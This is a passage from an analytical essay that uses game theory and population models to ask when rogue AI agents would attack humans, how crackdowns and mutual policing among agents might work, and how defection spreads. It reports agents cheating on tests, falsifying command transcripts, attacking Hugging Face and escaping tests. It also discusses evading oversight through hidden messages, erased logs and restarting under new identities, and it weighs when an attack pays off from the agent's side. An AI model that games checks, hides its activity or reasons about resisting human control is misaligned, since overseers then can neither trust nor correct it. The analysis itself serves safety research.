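If the 400 hold back, 950 agents have clean records. 900 of them are harmless and 50 are attackers that humans have missed, so an agent with a clean record is 95% likely to be harmless. Humans leave such agents alone, which gives the 400 a reason to keep their records clean. If the 400 attack, only 750 agents have clean records, and 250 of those are undetected attackers. An agent with a clean record is then only 67% likely to be harmless, which is too low for humans to leave it alone. Humans go after every agent, so the 400 gain nothing by holding back. Either situation can sustain itself with the same agents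 and the same humans.

Tirole then shows how a temporary shock can move a group permanently from the good situation to the bad one. Suppose everybody cheats once because the rewards are briefly very large. Their records are now tainted, so they have less reason to behave well. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but nobody can tell them from old offenders whose records look clean. If the suspicion will last long enough, a newcomer does better by cheating at once than by waiting to be trusted. The next newcomers face the same choice, so the group stays corrupt even after nearly all of the original offenders have left. In his example, a crackdown on corruption that lasts only one period changes nothing after it ends, though he has no general proof of this.

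A copy of a model that starts running the day after an attack would be in the newcomer's position. It could say that it did not exist at the time, but an attacker could say the same. Tirole's result requires slow replacement, so distrust of AI agents might fade sooner than distrust of officials if old copies disappear quickly. However, humans would need a way to know that the old copies had gone.

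The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Tirole's shock involves everybody, whereas one attack in a population of 1,000 barely changes the proportions above. It would shift them a lot only if humans took it as a sign of what many other agents would do, which they might if the attacker was one of 400 identical copies. Second, Tirole's officials keep the same identity throughout their careers. If a rogue agent can erase its logs and restart under another name, it has much less reason to protect its record, and even the good situation may be impossible to sustain.

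### When a partial crackdown is enough

A crackdown might end a population of agents without reaching all of them. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) model a population of misaligned agents that break into computers to start more agents. If the agents collaborate, the population may die out when it falls below a minimum size. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

The population changes according to

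τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ].

N is the number of agents, and τ is the time they take to make one joint attempt to add more. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and success adds an average of κ new agents per existing agent. During each attempt, the population loses a fraction μ of its members because they run out of computing resources, lose access to machines or get shut down. The population grows if p(N) is above μ/κ and shrinks if it is below.

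If the agents work separately, each one's chance of success does not depend on how many others there are. Removing half of them leaves the other half growing or shrinking at the same rate as before. If they divide up the work and share what they find, a larger population succeeds more often:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β).

In this formula p₀ is the success rate of a test population of N₀ agents, and β measures how much additional agents help. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical size,

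N* = N₀[(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

In Crawley and Tanaka's main example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the population needs a 20% success rate to replace its losses, and β is 0.035, which makes the critical size about 463 agents. A raid that removed 40% of a population of 1,000 would leave 600 agents, enough for the population to recover. A raid that removed 60% would leave 400, and their numbers would fall even if humans did nothing more.

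The number of agents would fall slowly, however. By the same formulas, 400 agents would still replace about 98% of their losses. If better models or tools raised the success rate of 16 agents from 10% to 11%, the critical size would drop to about 336 and the survivors would start growing again. A single raid that only just succeeded would therefore give humans more time, but they would have to act before the agents could recover.

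A lasting crackdown does more, because it raises μ and with it the critical size. The table applies the formula to the same example.

| Increase in the rate at which agents are lost | Success rate needed to replace losses | Critical size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 463 |
| A quarter | 25% | about 2,900 |
| A half | 30% | about 21,000 |
| Double | 40% | about 1.7 million |

The critical size rises so steeply because β is small, so raising the success rate slightly takes many more agents. Nobody has measured β for this task. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's results for teams of 1, 4 and 16 agents writing exploits for known software flaws. Crawley and Tanaka fit β values between 0.025 and 0.069 to those results. As β increases across that range, the critical size in the main example falls from about 1,800 to 88. They treat these fits as a consistency check, since three team sizes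 can't establish a curve, and they call the whole model a toy theory.

Its assumptions matter as much as its numbers. It assumes that success adds agents in proportion to the existing population, as it might if one shared discovery let every agent start copies. It also assumes that agents never run out of computers to break into, and that neither the mix of agents nor each agent's risk of being lost changes with the population's size. If large populations are easier to detect, μ would fall as a crackdown shrank the population, and the last well-hidden agents might be the hardest to remove. That would fit METR's doubts about hidden clusters.

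Collaboration might also stop helping at some point. In one variant, a shared bottleneck limits how much useful work the agents can do together, and if β is low enough, populations of every size shrink. In another, the agents get in each other's way, so the population grows only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 members. Cutting a population of 4,000 to 2,000 would then achieve little, because a population of either size would move towards about 2,610.

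A mixed population may have no single critical size. Agents with incompatible goals might not share discoveries, so 1,000 agents could function as ten separate groups of 100. In the main example, all ten groups would already be shrinking, although a united population of 1,000 would grow. A crackdown would tend to eliminate small groups first, including groups that had nothing to do with the attack.

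In the model, L is larger than it first appears for agents that do depend on collaborators. An agent that survives the crackdown could still lose everything later because too few others are left to work with. This gives it more reason not to provoke humans, but it also means the agent has more to lose if another agent attacks them.

### What a crackdown would cost humans

Rogue agents would depend on the same chips, networks and payment systems as everybody else. Humans could therefore cut them off, but doing so would also disrupt other users. In the discussion of *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, one reader asks how a government could ban all GPU clusters without wiping out a lot of work unrelated to AI. If it exempted other uses, AI work could be disguised as one of them.

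How much disruption a response causes depends on where the agents are. A hosting company that shuts down a rented server loses one customer, but closing the whole data centre cuts off every business in it. Freezing suspicious payments would also freeze some innocent people's payments. Removing agents from household devices might mean asking hundreds of thousands of people to disconnect televisions that seem to work normally. A broad ban on AI agents would also stop the ones that companies and individuals use legitimately and rely on more every month.

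Suppose a crackdown would do humans 50 units of harm and prevent further attacks that would do them 20. They would do better to tolerate the attacks, and agents that understood this could steal moderate amounts for a long time. A crackdown becomes worthwhile only when the attacks it would prevent are expected to do more than 50 units of harm, perhaps because one attack has convinced people that a much worse one is coming.

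A hosting company that closes a data centre bears most of the cost, while the whole world shares the benefit. If the closure costs the company 10 and saves the company 1 and everybody else 100, the company will not close it voluntarily. This is the same problem the agents have in the externality example, except that humans have governments that can compel or compensate the company.

A crackdown can also create new dangers. Once it starts, agents that had been holding back have little left to lose by attacking. Humans might also start a crackdown they cannot finish, because nobody can measure the agents' strength very well. Goldstein counts this kind of misjudgement among the main causes of war.

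### Whether a crackdown would come

People in AI safety have argued for years about warning shots, incidents that cause limited harm and might persuade humanity to take AI risk seriously. They usually ask whether governments would restrict AI development in time. A rogue agent, however, has to worry about any response that leaves it worse off, including a foolish one.

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Soares saw little reason to expect governments to respond well to an AI disaster, given how they responded to Covid. The pandemic killed tens of millions of people but did not lead to a global ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He thought such a ban should have been much easier than restraining AI, because only a few researchers wanted to do the work and there was little money in it. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares described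 the response to AI systems lying and attempting to escape in tests as "a collective shrug".

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argues that an AI disaster should be compared to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant rather than to Covid, because people saw the pandemic as a natural disaster, whereas an AI disaster would have an industry to blame. The Three Mile Island accident did not conclusively kill anyone, but according to the essay, the regulation that followed made new American reactors uneconomic.

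Three Mile Island seems the better comparison for an attack by a rogue agent. The attack would be deliberate, or look deliberate, and people would have something to be angry at. Governments may also find it easier to act against rogue agents than against AI companies. One reply to Soares cites researcher Anders Sandberg's rule of thumb that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. Many people want more capable AI, but hardly anyone except criminals wants an uncontrolled agent on a stolen server.

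Rogue agents would also be at risk if the pessimists are right. Soares doubts that humans would respond well enough to solve the problem, but he and Yudkowsky accept that a minor AI catastrophe could lead to a harsh response if politicians were already looking for an excuse. A panicked, badly aimed response could take away an agent's server without making humanity safer.

Others think leaders might act before any disaster. *Warning shots*, an essay written after the Hugging Face attack, argues that politicians could wait for most disasters to happen before acting because their own lives were not at risk, but an AI catastrophe could kill them too. One reader replies that most people's beliefs about such things are emotional, and that abstract predictions rarely change them. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers AI-caused pandemics, military uses and attacks on critical infrastructure,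 and concludes that it is quite plausible no warning shot will ever produce an adequate response.

The reactions in 2026 partly support both views. Companies acted within weeks or months, although nobody had died. OpenAI wiped the message board its agents had used and, as Platformer reports, later announced changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring. It also let outside researchers investigate, which no law required. In October, after incidents involving its own models, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This was a small collective sanction, because it also restricted models that had not been involved in the incidents.

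Concern also spread beyond the company responsible. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said the right response was to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to Anthropic. Humans were treating one company's agents as evidence about another's, much as Tirole's model would suggest.

The broadest proposal was a letter in July, in which nearly 1,400 technology company employees asked the US government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI. A slowdown could affect every frontier developer, but the letter was only a request. According to Platformer, investors objected that talk of a slowdown was an attempt by the leading companies to capture their regulators, or a threat to open-source development. As of early December, the proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI had not become law, and the European Union's inquiries concerned what companies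 had already done.

The measures that took effect quickly were those a company could impose on its own systems, while broader ones had yet to take effect. It is too early to say whether any of them will last. Changes to infrastructure and monitoring are probably the most likely to last, since they are easier to keep than a ban on internet access, which makes realistic testing harder.

None of these measures affected an agent outside a company's control, and no lasting population of such agents was known to exist. The record therefore mostly covers agents on their developers' machines, for which q and L both appear to be high. It gives some reason to expect that humans would be alarmed by an attack from a rogue agent, but very little evidence that they could then act effectively on hardware scattered across several countries.

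## How the expectation of defection spreads it

An agent has less reason to avoid provoking humans if it expects them to crack down whatever it does. If another agent has just attacked a power company, or seems about to, a crackdown may be coming anyway, so the agent might as well take what it can first. A whole population of agents can end up attacking this way, even though every one of them would have preferred that none did.

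### When a crackdown seems likely anyway

Let c be an agent's estimate of the chance that other agents will provoke a crackdown. If it holds back, it expects to lose cL. If it attacks, it escapes a crackdown only if neither the others nor its own attack provokes one, which has a probability of (1 − c)(1 − q). The chance of a crackdown is then c + q(1 − c), so the agent's own attack has added only q(1 − c). It attacks when

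g > q(1 − c)L.

An agent with g = 2, q = 0.5 and L = 10 that expects no trouble from the others holds back, because an attack would gain it 2 but add an expected loss of 5. If it puts c at 0.5, the extra expected loss falls to 2.5, which still deters it. At c = 0.6 the extra loss equals the gain, and above that the agent attacks. In general, an agent attacks once c exceeds 1 − g/(qL).

In a large population, a slight suspicion of the others is enough to make this agent attack. Suppose it thinks that each of the others is equally likely to attack, and that each attack has an independent 50% chance of provoking a crackdown. In a population of ten, it stops holding back if it puts each other agent's chance of attacking above about 19%. With 100 agents the threshold is 1.8%, and with 1,000 it is 0.18%, so an agent that was 99.8% sure that each of the others would hold back would still do better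 by attacking.

The condition assumes that the agent keeps its gain after a crackdown. This holds for a finished task or money already spent, but not for stolen processor time that humans cut off in the crackdown. If a crackdown would also wipe out the gain, the agent compares (1 − c)(1 − q)g with q(1 − c)L. The factor (1 − c) cancels, so the agent's expectations about the others make no difference unless it is certain of a crackdown. The fear of a crackdown therefore spreads defection mainly among agents that can gain something lasting.

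An agent that expects a crackdown next year still loses a year if it provokes one today, so c should count only crackdowns that would happen about as soon as the one it might cause.

### How one attack becomes many

Agents with different gains give up restraint at different points. Granovetter (1978) analysed this kind of situation in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, using the example of a riot. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person does. Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person breaks a window but nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would probably describe the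 first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

Rogue agents' thresholds follow from the condition above. If m other agents attack, and each has an independent 50% chance of provoking a crackdown, then c = 1 − 0.5^m. With L = 10, the gain needed to make an attack worthwhile falls quickly:

| Other agents attacking | Chance of a crackdown anyway | Chance added by one more attack | Attack worthwhile if the gain is above |
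|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 5 |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 75% | 12.5% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 6.3% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 94% | 3.1% | 0.31 |

For example, in a group of ten agents, three might gain 4, 2 and 1 from attacking, and the other seven 0.5 each. An agent that expects no other attacks will attack only if its gain exceeds 5, so if all ten expect restraint from each other, nobody attacks. If a reckless agent with a gain of 6 joins the group, it attacks, which makes attacking worthwhile for the agent with a gain of 4. With two attackers, the agent with a gain of 2 also attacks, then the one with a gain of 1, and then the rest. If the highest gain among the original ten were 2 instead of 4, the reckless agent would attack alone, because one attack brings in only agents with gains above 2.5.

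| Reckless agents added | Gains of 4, 2, 1 and seven of 0.5 | Gains of 2, 2, 1 and seven of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody attacks | Nobody attacks |
| One | All 11 attack | Only the reckless agent attacks |
| Two | All 12 attack | All 12 attack |

Whether one extra defector tips a population depends on whether other agents are close to attacking. Variation around a fixed average made little difference to the chance of a first attack, but it can greatly affect what follows. Granovetter gives the example of 100 people whose thresholds for joining a riot are normally distributed with an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases to roughly 12.2, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six. Above that point, it jumps to nearly 100.

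Whether defection spreads also depends partly on luck. Granovetter calculates that if crowds of 100 form at random from a large population in which every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common, just over half of them will produce at most one rioter. A population of rogue agents that stayed quiet through one attack might therefore not have done so if one or two of its members had been different.

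A cascade also requires other agents to learn of the attack and act on it before humans decide how to respond. The companies involved in the 2026 incidents took weeks or months to respond, while an agent that follows the news could learn of an attack within minutes. A small model that runs on a television box and never checks the news would not join in.

### Attacking out of fear alone

Defection can spread without anyone attacking first. Suppose the same ten agents, with gains of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 and no reckless agent among them, each expect the other nine to attack. Each then puts the chance of a crackdown at 99.8%, so even a gain of 0.5 is worth taking. All ten attack, as expected, and each gains at most 4 but loses almost 10.

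The economists Baliga and Sjöström show in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) how a very small chance of meeting an aggressor can lead everyone to this outcome. They credit the basic idea to Thomas Schelling (1960). Their later article, *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011), has a version that is easy to illustrate with numbers. Two players each choose whether to attack. A player who attacks an opponent that holds back gains 1, and one who holds back while the opponent attacks loses 10. Attacking also subtracts an amount from the attacker's payoff. Each player knows only its own amount, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9.

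One player in nine has a cost below 1 and attacks whatever they expect the other player to do. The risk of facing such a player makes attacking worthwhile for anyone with a cost below 2. Two players in nine will then attack, which makes it worthwhile for anyone with a cost below 3, and so on until everybody attacks. If costs range up to 12 instead, a sixth of players have costs above 10 and hold back even when they are certain of being attacked. Because of them, the spiral stops at a cost of 4, and only a third of players attack.

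Rogue agents fit this game imperfectly, because they would attack humans and harm each other only through the crackdown. They might still fear being caught unprepared, for example before they had hidden spare copies or taken extra hardware. An agent that wanted a crackdown on its rivals could also exploit this fear without attacking anyone. Baliga and Sjöström study a variation with a third party that openly wants conflict, and show that its threats can make both players more aggressive. Neither player can safely ignore the threats, because each expects the other to react to them.

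Some experimental evidence suggests that pessimism alone can make AI agents defect. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four agents play ten rounds of a game in which they could contribute to a common pot and pay to punish each other. Some agents had first played short games that reward betrayal and been given strategic lessons that another AI model drew from them. These agents earned 27% less than agents with no history. One decided to defect from the first round to avoid being the only one to cooperate. When the researchers replaced the lessons with bland advice, agents that had played the same short games did better than those with no history, so the harm apparently came from the expectations the lessons created.

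### What communication can fix

Economists call a situation an assurance problem when every agent would hold back if it were sure that all the others would. The term comes from Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, explains that Sen contrasted it with a many-player version of the prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody defected.

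Rogue agents could face either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance problem, depending on how reliably humans respond to attacks. With g = 2 and L = 10, the threshold is a 20% chance that an attack provokes a crackdown. At 10%, agents face a prisoner's dilemma, because attacking adds at most 1 to an agent's expected loss, less than the 2 it gains. At 50%, they face an assurance problem, because attacking is worthwhile only if the agent expects enough trouble from others.

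In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains by attacking even if it has proof that the other 999 will hold back, so preventing attacks would take penalties or a binding agreement. In the assurance problem, an agent will hold back if it has credible news that the others will. Ideally the news would also be common knowledge, meaning that everybody has heard it, everybody knows that everybody has heard it, and so on. Without common knowledge, agent A might trust agent B but suspect that B does not trust A, and A would then have to worry that B will attack out of fear.

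Experiments with the stag hunt, a standard assurance game, show how much the expectation of defection can matter to AI agents. In Madmoun and Lahlou's version, groups of four different models never cooperated without communication, but letting each agent broadcast one word raised cooperation to 96.7%. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, then limited each agent to messages from its two neighbours. All four agents cooperated in only 5% of rounds when they knew about the limit, but in every round when the researchers hid the same messages without telling them. El Mir and colleagues suspect that the informed agents worried about the intentions of players they could not hear. However, the uninformed agents also did not know how many players there were, which may explain part of the difference.

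Promises are only useful if agents believe them. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that in a stag hunt each player wants the others to cooperate whatever it plans to do itself, so a promise to cooperate is weak evidence that the player will. When El Mir and colleagues included one agent that always promised to cooperate and never did, cooperation among the others fell from 98% in the first round to 43% in the second.

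Baliga and Sjöström partly answered Aumann's objection for two players. Some players mostly want to know what the other will do so that they can match it. They do best by sending an aggressive message, because the reply settles what will happen next, even though that may be an attack. Since these players don't send conciliatory messages, two players who both do have better grounds for trusting each other. If players who always attack are rare enough, the chance of a conflict can fall from certainty to almost zero.

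That result is hard to extend to 1,000 agents, because a group that large probably contains at least one agent that always attacks, even if such agents are rare. Honest communication might then only confirm that a crackdown is likely.

Present-day agents may respond to talk even when, in theory, they have less reason to. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested small models in ten-round games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Non-binding messages raised the share of rounds in which both players cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points in every game. The players did not know when a game would end, so cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma could have been sensible. Messages worked less well in Madmoun and Lahlou's common-pot game. When the return on contributions was low, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%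 but reduced average earnings by about 30%, because other agents exploited and punished those that announced their willingness to cooperate.

### Reasons to hold back when others attack

An agent that is certain of a crackdown may still have something to lose by joining in, if joining would bring a worse punishment. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, the economist Stigler (1974) says that a worse offence should always bring a worse punishment, and calls this principle marginal deterrence. If the penalty for stealing five dollars is the loss of a hand, a thief might as well steal 5,000.

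Similarly, if a crackdown takes everything from every agent, humans have nothing left to threaten attackers with. Suppose instead that it takes 6 of each agent's 10, and that humans identify 60% of attackers and take the other 4 from them. An agent that is certain of a crackdown would still expect to lose 2.4 by joining the attack, so it would not join for a gain of 2. If humans identified fewer than half of the attackers, it would.

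Stigler also observes that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it narrows the difference in outcome between breaking the law and obeying it. A collective sanction on rogue agents would have this effect by design. Mookherjee and Png (1994) conclude in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* that the best system of penalties makes some very minor harmful acts legal. For rogue agents, this could mean tolerating a little stolen processor time so that the penalty for attacking a hospital stays much higher than the penalty for minor offences.

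If humans respond only after several attacks, cooperation can survive one defector. In the four-player stag hunt, a single defector makes success impossible. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) ran a version that needed only three cooperators out of five, and secretly reversed some agents' choices. The agents' original choices would have been enough for success in 97% of rounds when one agent's choices were reversed, and in 78% when four agents' were, although the four reversals made most of those rounds fail. The agents were fairly slow to give up on each other. A tolerant human response could keep rogue agents patient in the same way, but it would also give the first few attackers little to fear.

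Some agents might prefer to hide while investigators deal with others. Suppose investigators can clear 100 machines a week and start with the most conspicuous agents. If 300 agents attack, a quiet one has three weeks to move its copies somewhere safer, and it would lose that time by joining the attack. Baliga and Sjöström point out that when one side's aggression makes the other less inclined to attack, uncertainty can help keep the peace. But limited human capacity can also encourage attackers. Each of the 300 has a one-in-three chance of being shut down in the first week, while an agent that attacks alone is certain to be. Similarly, Granovetter's rioters join because each person's risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows.

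### What agents do after seeing another agent cheat

The best measurements of how misbehaviour spreads between AI agents concern cheating on programming tasks. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Agents had instructions not to use any trick to get past the test and to report a task they could not complete. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

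When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of their members' work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. A single accepted cheat in the record also increased cheating in other models, from 9% to 86% of agents with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. Vaid had an AI reviewer read the code, and it rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Even so, 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheating teammate had been penalised. Agents may have copied rejected cheats because the record still showed them a method that gets past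 the test.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and no work was labelled as accepted or rejected. One agent in each network cheated in every round. Cheating among the others rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. That comparison was not randomised, so some of the gap may exist because some problems made cheating easier for everybody. Warnings from honest agents kept the final figure down to 12%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

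These agents risked almost nothing by cheating. An honest solution would fail the faulty test anyway, so an agent whose cheat was rejected did no worse on the test than one that had followed the rules. Agents working alone usually obeyed an instruction, but the experiments show that another agent's example can easily undermine that obedience. The experiments don't test whether agents would copy an attack that could get them shut down. Vaid's audit experiment comes closest. Most agents in it were still willing to copy the cheat after learning that one teammate had been penalised, but they had no particular reason to think that the penalty was severe. Agents have also joined in outside coding tests. METR (2026) documented agents that came across an unauthorised message board and joined the attack on Hugging Face.

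The effect of an accepted cheat suggests another way for attacks to spread. An unpunished attack is evidence that q is low, and an agent that thinks q is low enough will attack even if it expects no other agent to cause trouble. Other agents might therefore follow the first attacker because they think a crackdown is now inevitable, or because they think none will come. Humans could avoid encouraging either belief by acting quickly and visibly against the attacker alone, if they could find it.

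One model in the experiments, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied a cheat. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in every one. A cascade might not spread through a population with many such agents, as in the version of the two-player game with firmly peaceful players.

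## What agents would need in order to police one another

Agents that would lose from a crackdown have a reason to stop a defector before it attacks. Policing means watching, stopping, punishing or reporting other agents to prevent a crackdown. For it to work, some agent has to notice a planned attack, work out which agent is behind it and stop that agent in time. If each of these three steps succeeds 90% of the time, policing stops only about 73% of attacks. Somebody also has to take on the burden of doing this work.

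### How many attacks policing must stop

Let s be the share of attempted attacks that policing stops, and let p again be the chance that a given agent attempts one in a year. The chance of at least one successful attack among N independent agents is

1 − [1 − p(1 − s)]^N.

The table shows how large s must be to keep that chance below 10% when p = 0.001.

| Agents | Chance of a successful attack without policing | Share of attempts that policing must stop |
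|---|---|---|
| 100 | just under 10% | none |
| 1,000 | 63% | about 90% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | about 99% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | about 99.9% |

With ten times as many agents, policing can miss only a tenth as large a share of attacks. The same is true over a period ten times as long, so keeping the risk of a successful attack by any of 1,000 agents below 10% for a decade requires stopping about 99% of attacks. To achieve that, noticing, identifying and stopping attacks would each have to work about 99.7% of the time.

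Having several watchers helps if they make different mistakes. If each watcher notices half of all planned attacks, four independent watchers together notice 94% of them, and seven notice 99%. Seven copies of one model might all overlook the same attacks and do no better than a single copy.

False alarms are a problem because attacks are rare. A population of 1,000 agents with p = 0.001 attempts about one attack a year. If watchers wrongly flag 1% of harmless agents each year, they raise about ten false alarms for every real attack. Deleting every suspect would mostly destroy harmless agents, so harmless agents would have little reason to support the policing. Pausing a suspect for an hour would do much less harm if the suspicion were wrong.

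### Why punishment afterwards is not enough

The threat of punishment cannot deter an agent that has little to lose, or one whose goal requires only one attack, such as destroying a particular database. If the attack succeeds, humans may also shut down the agents that were supposed to punish the attacker. Other agents therefore have to stop such an attack before it happens.

Agents that care about something beyond their own survival are an exception. Other agents could threaten to delete an attacker's copies or to work against its goal. These threats could deter an agent that doesn't mind being deleted, but not one that would achieve everything it wants through the attack itself.

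When agents have something to lose, prevention and punishment reinforce each other, because policing that stops more attempts can deter agents with a smaller penalty. The attacker in the earlier externality example expected to come out ahead by 1. Suppose policing stops a share s of attempts, and an agent that is stopped gains nothing and pays a penalty F. Attacking is then worthwhile only if 1 − s is greater than sF. To deter the agent, the penalty has to be at least 9 when policing stops 10% of attempts, 1 when it stops 50%, and about 0.11 when it stops 90%.

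Small penalties are common in communities that manage a shared resource. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that had lasted for centuries with others that had failed. In *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, she says she was surprised to find graduated sanctions, which depend on the seriousness and context of the offence and often start very low. She was surprised because she knew, after 15 years of research on city policing, the economic argument that penalties must be high enough to make crime unprofitable, and the first penalty in many of these communities was too small to do that.

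Ostrom thinks the first penalty works mainly as information. The offender learns that others have noticed, and everybody else learns that someone is checking. The first penalty also allows for honest mistakes and hardship. If nobody reacted to the offence, people who cooperate only as long as others do might stop. Later research mostly supports her. *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas, 2009) reviewed 112 studies and found 40 cases that supported the principle of graduated sanctions and eight that did not.

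Unlike a fishery, a population of rogue agents might not survive a first offence. Graduated sanctions would therefore suit only the minor offences that could draw human attention, such as careless theft of processor time. The agents would have to stop a more serious offence, such as shutting down a hospital, before it happened even once.

### Seeing an attack coming

In some ways, software agents are easier to watch than people. Many write out their plans as text before they act, and their machines can log every command. Another agent could read those logs continuously and compare them with the logs of thousands of others. If it had the suspect's weights, it could also run a copy in a staged situation to see whether the copy attacked. But the copy may behave differently from the suspect if the staging gets important details wrong.

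All of this requires access to other agents' logs. Agents working for one company may have that access, but rogue agents on separate machines probably would not. A rogue agent has good reasons to keep its logs private, since they reveal where it runs and how it gets money. It can also show others a false log. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified transcripts of their commands, and they had far less time to prepare than a long-lived rogue agent would have.

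A defector could also recruit accomplices without the watchers noticing. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* suggests that superintelligent AI systems could hide messages in slightly unusual phrasing or programming habits. Using another AI to look for these messages is risky, because the first one it decodes might persuade it to change sides. The essay discusses this risk for human overseers, but agents that police each other would face it too.

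Watchers also have to be careful about what they publish. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheats from a shared record even when it showed that a reviewer had rejected those cheats. Other agents might therefore learn how to attack from a public log of failed attacks, unless the log left out the method.

### Telling agents apart

A rogue agent may be able to escape a bad reputation within seconds by restarting under another name. It can also run a hundred accounts at once to appear to have many supporters, or leave evidence that points to an identical copy of itself.

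It isn't obvious what should count as the same agent. If a copy attacks after a conversation that changed its goals, its weights may be identical to those of 400 harmless copies, and punishing all of them would be collective punishment. But the copies' similarity also helps the agents doing the policing, who can check whether the others have had the same kind of conversation.

One remedy is to make identities expensive. Newcomers could leave a deposit that they lose if they are caught attacking. If the police identify 80% of attackers and an attack brings a net gain of 1, a deposit of 1.25 removes the expected profit. However, honest agents would have to tie up 1.25 as well. Copies that can barely pay their daily rent could not afford this, so the scheme would shut out the poorest agents, which already have the least to lose.

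Clear membership seems to matter in human communities too. Cox and colleagues found 72 cases that supported Ostrom's principle that the group of users should be well defined, and 13 that did not. Ostrom argues that clear membership helps because people restrain themselves more readily when they know who else has agreed to do so.

### The bad-apples theorem

Sometimes it is impossible to treat one agent differently from another. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, prove that a few incorrigible players can then make cooperation impossible in a large group. Their theorem has three conditions:

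- **Anonymity.** A player's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others take each action, so nobody can single out a particular player for reward or punishment.
- **A harmful action that pays.** Some players, the bad apples, always take a certain action. Whenever one player takes it and another does not, the player who takes it earns more.
- **Uncertain numbers.** Any particular number of bad apples is about as likely as one more. This is true of a large population if each player independently has the same fixed chance of being one.

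Under these conditions, rational players in a large population almost always take the harmful action too. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. It holds however patient the players are and whether or not they can observe every past action.

The proof considers a rational player who imitates a bad apple. To everyone else, the population then appears to contain one more bad apple. Such a population was nearly as likely to begin with, so on average the imitation changes their behaviour very little. Bad apples therefore cannot earn much more than rational players in equilibrium, because otherwise rational players would imitate them. But bad apples earn more whenever rational players choose a different action from theirs, so rational players can rarely do so.

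Sugaya and Wolitzky also show how rarely. The share of the time that rational players avoid the harmful action is at most

[(1 + c)/c] × Δ.

Here c is the smallest advantage of the harmful action, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. Δ measures how much one extra bad apple changes the probabilities of the different totals. If each player's chance of being a bad apple is independent of the others, and there are n bad apples on average, Δ is roughly 1/√(2πn) unless n is very small.

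A collective sanction can create these conditions if attackers keep their gains. With a gain of 2 and a loss of 10, payoffs range from −10 to 2, so c is 2/12 and the multiplier (1 + c)/c is 7. The table assumes that one agent in 1,000 is a bad apple.

| Agents | Average number of bad apples | Highest possible rate of restraint among the others |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 88% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 28% |
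| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 9% |

These figures are upper limits, and restraint could fail with far fewer agents. If each attack has a 50% chance of provoking a crackdown, the bad apples alone give an agent with these payoffs enough reason to attack once there are about 1,800 agents. According to the theorem, no scheme of promises and threats can sustain restraint beyond these limits as long as the agents remain anonymous.

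If agents can recognise each other, each pair can cooperate until one cheats the other, so a defector ruins only its own relationships. But in a very large population, any two agents may meet too rarely to care about losing each other's cooperation. Much larger groups of rational players can sustain cooperation if anyone who sees a defection stops cooperating with everybody, but then a single defector makes cooperation collapse across the whole group.

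### Who pays for policing

Even if agents could find the attacker, each might leave the others to stop it. In the externality example, each of the 999 bystanders loses an expected 1 from an attack. Stopping the attack would save them 999 in total, but if the agent that stops it loses 5 by doing so, no bystander would gain by acting alone. Leaving others to bear the burden of punishing defectors is called second-order free-riding.

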